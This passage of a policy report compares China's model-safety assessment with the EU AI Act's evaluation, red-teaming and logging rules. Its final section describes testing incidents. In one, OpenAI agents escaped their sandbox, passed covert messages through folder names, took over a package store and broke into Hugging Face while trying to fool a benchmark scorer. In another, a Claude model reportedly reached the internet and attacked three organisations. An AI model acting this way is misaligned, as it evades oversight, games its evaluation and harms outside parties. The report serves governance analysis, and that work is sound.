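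The two refusal marks work well together. A model that refused everything would produce no unacceptable content and get full marks on the questions it must refuse, but it would fail the last set of questions, which tests for excessive refusal. Those questions cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, among other subjects. Many safety tests elsewhere count only harmful answers, so a model that refuses everything does well on them.

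### What 900 out of 1,000 supports

If a model gives exactly 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions, its score of 90 percent is an estimate of how it would do on all questions of this kind. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) is roughly 88 to 92 percent. The model's true rate could well be a little below the pass mark. For the smaller refusal test, 285 refusals out of 300 are compatible with a true rate of about 92 to 97 percent.

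A model whose true rate is 89 percent, just short of the 90 percent pass mark, has about a 17 percent chance of passing on one sample. The standard does not limit repeat attempts, and a company that drew five fresh samples from a large question bank would have about a 60 percent chance of passing at least once. An assessor could prevent this by counting every attempt, or by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above 90 percent. With 1,000 questions, the interval rule would raise the effective pass mark to about 92 percent.

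The pass mark also allows many bad answers. At a true rate of 90 percent, a model asked a million questions like those in the bank would give 100,000 unacceptable answers. Ordinary users would see a much smaller share, since the company writes the questions to provoke risky answers. But the 90 percent is an overall figure with no minimum for each risk, so failures can be concentrated in a few of them. If a bank of 2,000 had the minimum 50 questions each on terrorism, ethnic hatred and gender discrimination, a model could fail all 150, get everything else right, and still score about 92.5 percent.

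The refusal test is stricter. If a risk has only the minimum 20 questions in a bank of 500, a model that answered all of them but refused the rest would refuse about 96 percent overall and usually pass. A model that did this for two such risks would refuse about 92 percent and fail.

Allowing one failure in ten may be reasonable for rude or slanted answers, which do limited harm and can be corrected, but it makes no sense for instructions that could kill thousands of people. Showing that such dangerous failures are very rare takes far more trials than the Chinese test uses. The EU AI Act requires standardised testing protocols but does not set a single passing score as China does.

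### Who writes and marks the test

The company writes the questions, draws the sample and can mark the answers itself. The 2024 document allowed it to hire an outside agency instead, and required the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part to sign an in-house report. The 2025 version drops the signature rule. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax are among the organisations listed as drafters of the standard. The developer therefore knows the test in advance, which was Apollo Research's worry, and also chooses the questions.

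The officials' own questions are therefore probably the most important check. They also seem to make companies do far more than the standard requires. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Language Log quotes, the regulator told companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, 10 to 35 times the standard's minimum. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, 10 to 20 times the minimum, and about half of these concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These figures date from 2024, before the national standard, and come from unnamed people familiar with the process. If they are still roughly right, the published minimums are a poor guide to how much work companies must do.

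Many companies have filed despite the cost. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 completed filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration counted 1,245 filings and, separately, 955 registered apps. New filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. Foreign companies file too. A headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple completed a filing in November to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops.

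These totals count only successes. The regulator's notice omits how many applicants failed and how long the others waited, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate or an average delay. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) relays a report that some officials hesitate to regulate too much in case China falls into the second tier.

It is also unclear how closely companies follow the standard. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, a summary by a research centre at Georgetown University, expresses doubt that companies rushing out new models will heed all of it. Even with the filing system, the government still has to police products after launch. The first stage of a government campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest. That is more than ten times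 the number of services that have completed a filing, though the digest gives no breakdown of the 14,000.

The 5 percent limit probably does less to prevent over-refusal than it appears to. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test that put the same questions to three Chinese chatbots, on subjects the authorities consider sensitive. When a question touched on the legitimacy of one-party rule or the current leadership, the chatbots repeated official rhetoric word for word. Such an answer would count in the model's favour on both tests, because it is not a refusal and contains none of the 31 risks. A chatbot can therefore meet the limit by answering questions about China's political system with nothing beyond the official position.

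### Records

China's rules on generative AI impose no general duty to log what a system does. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that finds people using its service for illegal activities must act against them, keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. To protect privacy, Article 11 forbids providers to illegally retain inputs or usage records that could identify a user. Neither the Measures nor the 2025 standard sets a retention period for these records, so general laws such as the Cybersecurity Law apply. During an inspection, a provider must also explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

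The 2025 standard is more specific about records. Companies must keep collection records for training data they gather themselves, and an assessor following the reference method would sample at least 1,000 items and check for details such as a timestamp and a source. If a model runs on a phone or another device, the device must keep safety logs and either upload them when online or let someone export them. Otherwise nobody could reconstruct what the model had produced offline. Three of the services that completed filing in September and October 2026 run on phones.

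Such logs can help an investigator find out how a service came to produce banned content. They would be much less useful in a case like Heron's unauthorised server login, because the standard does not require a record of the tools an AI agent uses or the actions it takes.

### Dangerous abilities and agents

The assessment samples a model's answers, which may not reveal a dangerous ability. A system with Astra's hacking skills could pass if it refused the questions it was supposed to refuse. CSET concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* article that calls the assessment an ideological test. That fairly describes its largest part, though it also covers privacy, discrimination and trade secrets.

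The 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in chapter 4, and the required assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so no company had to test for these frontier risks. The 2025 standard leaves the passage out.

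Guidance has moved the other way. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the committee published in September under the regulator's direction, warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. It has a separate appendix on managing agent risks. The framework is not binding. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies.

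Officials also admit to gaps in the testing they already expect. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre said that routine professional testing was still urgently needed to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safeguards. By then, the national standard had required regular backdoor checks for ten months. Another speaker, from a state research institute, wanted to combine companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, which would at least address the problem of companies assessing themselves.

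For agents, China has so far relied on technical standards, rules for particular products and voluntary promises:

- Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports on a national standard of June 2026 that includes a unified identity system for agents. An identity of this kind could make it easier to trace an action to the agent that took it.
- Binding measures on AI services that imitate human company took effect on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen chose the same day to close their personalised agents, according to Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*. Doubao called it a product adjustment, and an observer they quote thought that weak commercial prospects had also played a part.
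- In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a pact on the development of agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, which include verification and stronger security but no test that an agent must pass.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group worked mainly at Chinese institutions, makes the clearest call for a different kind of test. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends dangerous-capability tests and red teaming before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way for people to take over or shut the system down. The report doesn't represent any government's position. China already has the institutions and procedures such a rule would need, including a filing process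 and a regulator used to testing models before launch, but its examiners would have to learn to measure a model's capabilities as well as its output. They would also need a legal basis for examining models that companies use only internally. A national AI law could provide one, and according to Merits & Tree, China's planning agency called in July for faster work on such a law.

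## The European Union: evaluation and adversarial testing of the most capable models

The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and to attack them to find weaknesses. Unlike China's assessment, it sets no pass mark and does not require official approval before launch. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, under which the developer decides whether to release a model but gives the regulator its reasoning. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce the Act's requirements for these models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

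### Which models the Act covers

The Act's rules on models apply to general-purpose AI, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to a CSET analysis (2025), the threshold for such models is 10^23 operations of training compute. Developers of models above this threshold must document them and follow EU copyright law. Developers of models with systemic risk have much heavier duties.

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. CSET names GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models above that line, and all four are now well behind the frontier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold, or after it becomes clear that the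 model will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Annex XIII of the Act lists them:

- the number of parameters (the model's weights)
- the size and quality of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
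- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model can work
- the number of business customers and registered users

The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can start this process by sending the Commission an alert. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs only a simple majority of the panel. The power to designate models partly makes up for the weakness of compute as a trigger. A model that reaches frontier ability with 10^24 operations escapes the presumption, but its benchmark results could still bring it under the rules. But a developer below the threshold gets no clear signal that it must notify anyone, so the Commission or the panel may have to find the model themselves.

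### The four duties

Article 55(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from developing, releasing or using the model
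- track, document and report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Adversarial testing is another name for red teaming. The Act requires it for every model in this group, so developers can't rely on benchmarks alone. They must also record the attacks so that the AI Office can later ask what the testers tried. But Article 55 doesn't specify how many testers there should be, how long they should have, which version of the model they should get or which findings should stop a release.

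The mention of standardised protocols is ahead of practice. Under the Act, European standards bodies are expected to write a harmonised standard, an official technical specification that developers can follow to show that they comply. As of early December 2026, there appears to be none for these evaluations. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes two ways to prepare: signing the Code of Practice or meeting the content of its chapters by other means. Testers share some tools. For example, UK AISI's open-source program Inspect lets different organisations run the same test in the same way. But common software doesn't settle which tasks to set, how hard to try to draw out an ability, or which score should cause alarm.

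EU financial law has much more exact testing rules than Article 55 of the AI Act. Under Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, authorities select the financial firms that must let a red team imitate a real attacker against their live systems. These firms must run a test at least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval. Testers need proven expertise, insurance, and either certification or a formal code of conduct. A firm may use its own staff if the authority agrees, but every third test needs outside testers, and the most significant banks must always use them. Supporting rules divide the exercise into preparation, research on likely attackers, at least twelve weeks of active attack, and a closing phase in which attackers and defenders replay events and the firm plans repairs. The authority then attests that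 the firm carried out the test properly. This regime also has no pass mark, and it requires tests at set intervals rather than before a product launch. But a large bank can't meet its requirements with a two-day exercise by its own staff, whereas an AI developer could at least try to argue that such an exercise satisfies Article 55.

### How the Code turns the duties into a procedure

The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the Article 55 duties, requires signatories to write a framework, look for risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable and report to the AI Office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes these steps measure by measure.

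Heron, the invented model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, is thirty times over the EU threshold, so the company knows before training starts that it must notify the Commission. If it has signed the Code, it must finalize its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release, and then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, the company must specify when during development it will run lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of training, and forecast when its models will pass the highest risk level they have reached so far.

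Next the company lists the risks. CSET reports that four are compulsory for every signatory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation

This closes some of the gaps between the companies' own frameworks. A signatory must assess hacking and manipulation before releasing a model in the EU, even if its own policy has no threshold for them. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each could cause harm.

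The Code lists benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and human uplift studies as types of test. Uplift studies compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The Code also requires some open-ended testing to find abilities that nobody predicted. The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, in numbers or in words.

To decide whether the risks are acceptable, the company compares those estimates with risk tiers it set in advance. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie beyond anything its models have reached, and the company must leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. Suppose Heron's company sets a tier at 60 percent on its hacking benchmark, with a margin of ten points. Heron's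 corrected score of 57.5 percent is below the tier but inside the margin, so the company can't treat the model as safely below the tier. A signatory may proceed with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict use or withdraw the model, and then assess it again.

CSET regrets that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but argues that setting tiers beforehand stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a launch. That is somewhat optimistic, because the Code lets a signatory update its framework if it records the reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office. Anthropic could still have rewritten its automated-research threshold and then amended it twice in 2026. But the AI Office would receive every change with an explanation, and could ask why a tier moved shortly before a model would have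 crossed it.

The last document is the model report, in which the company justifies its decision to accept the risks and describes its tests, safeguards and any outside evaluations. The company must give the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company hands over an interim report at once. Signatories keep their safety records for at least ten years. The public sees much less, and CSET criticises the Code for requiring companies to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

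### Outside evaluators

Besides doing its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release. Under an appendix to the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Heron's red team had three weeks, about five business days less. The appendix also requires that evaluators have adequate computing power, engineering help and access to the model, including versions with few safeguards when a test requires them.

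One of two exceptions lets a signatory skip the outside evaluation if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. This exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a company could also rely on it by offering terms that most of them would reject.

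The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. This avoids a month of testing for each small update, but it also makes red teaming depend on the results of benchmarks, which can miss a new kind of danger.

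After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of their models, including variants with minimal safeguards. They may not sue or block evaluators who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules, and must normally let these evaluators publish within 30 business days. These rules provide much of the protection that outside researchers asked for in the 2024 open letter, but only to evaluators the company has selected under its published criteria.

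### Developers who do not sign

A developer that does not follow the Code must still comply with the Act. Under Article 55(2), if it does not follow a harmonised standard either, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission recommended that such developers compare their measures with those in the Code, and warned them to expect more requests for information. Article 55 grants a presumption of conformity only to developers that follow a harmonised standard, although CSET describes it as the reward for signing the Code. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but has no guarantee that the Commission will agree.

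Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI expressed support. Refusing probably matters less than it seems to, because the Commission will judge other methods partly by how thorough the Code is. A company that tests much less than its signatory competitors would therefore have trouble arguing that its methods are adequate.

### Is a test a real condition of release?

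Testing is a condition of deployment in the EU in the sense that a developer breaks the law if it puts a model with systemic risk on the market without evaluating and adversarially testing it. But the developer judges the results, against a standard it sets itself if it has signed the Code, and can launch as soon as it is satisfied. The AI Office may receive the report on launch day or later, so it may not have had time to read it before the launch. In China, a developer has to wait for the regulator to complete its filing, whereas in the EU a launch goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes.

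The procedural rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, let the Commission order urgent interim measures, such as barring a developer from offering a model on the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power is the closest the regime comes to a veto, but the Commission has to justify using it.

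Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued in an interview reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) that if a company says its system is very dangerous, it should of course not put that system on the market. The Act she enforces contains no such ban. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards despite rating it Critical for hacking. Under the Code, a company in that position has to assess whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and it may conclude that it is.

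### The Commission's powers and their first use

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) matches the Commission's main powers to the Act's articles. By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only one of those powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Public use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Requests since 24 August |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or through independent experts | None |
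| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

€15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The rules on evaluation are the most far-reaching. The procedural act lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the machines that host it, and lets evaluators inspect and change the system's state while they use it. Their access can match or exceed that of the developer's own staff. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, a kind of secrecy Apollo Research had asked for. When appointing outside experts,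 the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer in at least the past twelve months.

It is less certain that the AI Office can use such access well. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced extra support from the Scientific Panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who will support model testing. The power to hire experts could add capacity. Even so, a small unit that has to examine several frontier developers at once will depend heavily on the developers' own reports.

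The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers would prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

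These questions had become urgent over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for developers to get their advanced models under control and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. Virkkunen said there that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

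She also confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the answers.

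### Does the Act reach tests inside a company?

Both incidents happened during testing, before the models went on sale, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act clearly excludes development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police the testing phase as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

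The Act's text strongly supports Scannell. It exempts research, testing and development before release, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for those purposes before they reach the market. If a developer never sells the model, it is hard to see how Article 55 could apply. The Commission's case is stronger if the model later goes on sale. Article 55(1)(b) requires the developer to assess risks that may stem from the model's development, and an escape during testing is good evidence that the developer underestimated one of them.

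If the Act does not apply to a model before its release, a company that uses the model internally for months, to write its code or speed up its research, may owe the EU very little during that time. The Code goes further, since signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission would have little means of enforcing that promise if the Act did not yet apply.

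### Cost and trade secrets

Companies began objecting before the Code took effect. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that rules which slowed approvals or exposed trade secrets could hold back the development and use of AI in Europe.

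The cost objection is weaker on money than on time. The testing duties apply only to models that are very expensive to train or that the Commission has singled out, and smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring. But twenty business days is about four weeks, a significant delay in a race where Amodei counted six weeks as a long one. A developer can shorten the wait by starting outside tests on an earlier version while it finishes the model, though the results may not hold for the version it sells. CSET thinks that training is too expensive for developers to make a separate model for Europe, so the tests could benefit users everywhere. However, a developer can still launch elsewhere first, in which case European users would wait and people elsewhere would use the model before the tests were finished.

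Article 55 requires the authorities to keep what they learn, including trade secrets, confidential. Outside experts must follow security protocols, and the Commission must check that these are in place before appointing them. A developer can object, with reasons, to an expert who is not independent or qualified. If another company under investigation needs to see a secret document to defend itself, the Commission can show it only to named outside advisers. The model's weights remain a concern because anyone who stole them could run the model. The rules require access to suit the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission would have to justify asking for a copy of the weights when evaluators could do the same work on the developer's own machines.

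In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other campaign groups make the opposite complaint, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to do much of this, and it could start modestly with an evaluation that repeats a developer's published tests.

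## The European Union's logging rules: what a system must record

The AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by intended use, whereas its evaluation and adversarial testing duties apply to very capable models regardless of use. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring people for credit, marking exams and identifying people by their faces. Annex I adds AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. A simple program that ranks job applicants therefore has to produce logs, but a frontier model that its developer uses only for research does not.

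Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
- helping the provider (the company that develops and sells the system) to monitor it after the sale
- helping the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to monitor it in operation

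The Act leaves the choice of fields to the provider, with one exception. A system for remote biometric identification, which might compare faces in a crowd with a watch list, must at least record when each use started and ended, which database it searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm such a match before anyone acts on it, and the record of who verified the result lets an inspector check that they did. The Act requires the input only for matches, which protects the privacy of passers-by but means the logs may not help anyone find the people the system missed.

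Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Authorities can demand a provider's logs with a reasoned request. But each company only has to keep logs under its control. If an employer runs a recruitment tool built on another company's model, the model's developer may hold the most informative records, and neither article clearly obliges it to keep them.

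### A condition of sale, but a record of use

Before a provider can lawfully sell a high-risk system, it must build in the ability to log and cover that ability in a check called the conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this check itself. An assessor can run the system to see whether the right entries appear. Logs of real use don't exist yet at this stage, so they can't inform the decision on the first release. They can later help an authority decide whether the system should stay on the market, and help the provider decide about the next version.

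A lawmaker who wanted logs to affect whether a system can launch could require a limited trial first and have an examiner read the logs from it. The Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, but does not require it.

The logging duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU adopted in June 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*). Most systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

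Late technical standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay. Two of them concern logging. In 2025, the international bodies ISO and IEC were still drafting ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, and the European standards bodies were still drafting prEN 18229-1, which also covers transparency and human oversight. Until there is a harmonised standard, each provider has to work out for itself what "events relevant for" the three purposes means. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the organisations that certify companies' management of AI. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it covers the certifiers' impartiality but not the quality of the evidence they rely on.

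### What a useful log contains

Suppose an employer uses an agent built on Heron, the invented model, to sort job applications. The agent reads each file, looks up the applicant in the company's records and proposes whom to reject. A useful log of one decision might look like this:

| Time | Entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Model version: Heron 2.1, screening rules 14, content filter on | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
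| 09:00:02 | Input: application 4417, with the instruction to assess it | Whether hidden text in the application steered the agent |
| 09:00:05 | Tool call: search old personnel files for the applicant | What the agent tried to do |
| 09:00:05 | Permission: read-only access, granted by the head of recruitment on 3 March | Whether the agent stayed within its rights, and who gave them |
| 09:00:06 | Result: one file found, read to the end | What the agent knew when it made its proposal |
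| 09:04:40 | Human approval: recruiter 12 confirmed the rejection after nine seconds | Whether a person really reviewed it |

The first entry should record the rules and filters that were actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a software package can silently load a reduced set of rules while keeping its usual name and version number. If the personnel database also keeps its own record of the search, an investigator can compare two records of the same event, only one of which the agent could have influenced.

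### Making later edits detectable

Article 12 requires automatic logs, but it doesn't require the provider to make tampering visible. An employer facing a discrimination claim could change a number in an ordinary log file, but a chain of hashes would expose the change.

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and the fingerprint before it. A toy version with three entries starts from 0. Each step adds the number in the entry to the previous fingerprint, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits.

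| Entry | Original fingerprint | If someone changes 9 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened 12 applications | 12² = 144, so 144 | 144 |
| Rejected 9 applicants | (144 + 9)² = 23,409, so 409 | (144 + 7)² = 22,801, so 801 |
| Sent 12 emails | (409 + 12)² = 177,241, so 241 | (801 + 12)² = 660,969, so 969 |

If the employer changes only the second entry, its stored fingerprint, 409, no longer matches. If the employer also recalculates everything that follows, the log looks consistent again but ends in 969. Anyone outside the company who kept the original 241 can see the log has changed. The employer therefore has to send its latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. The outsider stores a few characters each time and never needs to see the applications.

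The method can't detect a lie in the original entry or an event that nobody recorded. A record can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that took fingerprints of public web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of each page. For 74 of them, its software had stopped at its reading limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The fingerprints were correct, but only for the part the software had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose noting in each important record whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what was left out and why.

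### Grading the audit as well as the log

Tamper-proof records are of little use if the auditor reading them is compromised or has the same blind spots as the system. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a protocol that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales, with the lowest of the three as the overall grade.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the auditor shares with the system | What tampering the evidence can expose |
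|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team or agent under audit | The same model, tools and hosting | None, as it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Edits by the agent, through the provider's ordinary logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Later edits by the company, through signed records and an outside witness |
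| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component in common, and a separate route to the data | Records faked before signing, through hardware that proves which program produced them |

The protocol suggests a minimum score of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems. An ordinary log that satisfies Article 12 would fall short, with a 1 for evidence. A regulator's own auditor would get a 0 overall if it used the audited company's model to read the agent's own account of its actions.

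To see how much each scale matters, the paper calculates how often different audits would find and report a fault that the system had missed. It considers four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice, a rewritten log, and secret coordination between two agents. An internal team that used a second agent from the same model family and read ordinary logs would catch 5.9 percent of the first two kinds and none of the others. A regulator's auditor with entirely different technology would catch 85.9 percent of the hidden instructions and every duplicate invoice, but with only ordinary logs it would still miss every rewritten log and every case of secret coordination.

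These figures come from assumed values, not real audits. Under other plausible assumptions, the 5.9 percent figure ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. The zeros follow from the assumption, which is hard to dispute, that an auditor can't find a fault that left no trustworthy trace. The overall grade is less convincing as a legal minimum, because a rule requiring grade 2 would reject a better audit than some it accepts. In the same model, an internal team with top marks on the other two scales catches at least 51.6 percent of every kind of fault, while an audit with a 2 on every scale can catch as little as 45.8 percent.

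### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack software through one specified weakness. The Act's logging duty would not have covered these agents because they were running in internal tests, but outsiders examined their logs unusually thoroughly.

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. But the agents could fetch software packages from a shared store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents communicated through this store by creating folders whose names were messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve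 as instructed, and they tried to learn from Hugging Face how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The technical report by OpenAI shows how many warnings came first:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
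- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. It linked them to the break-in the next day.

Some OpenAI staff had therefore read records of the trouble more than six weeks before the attack. The company writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. It also estimates that its current monitoring, in which AI reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the June alert reached people too, and they let the run continue. An alert is only useful if the person who receives it recognises the danger and has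 the authority to stop the test.

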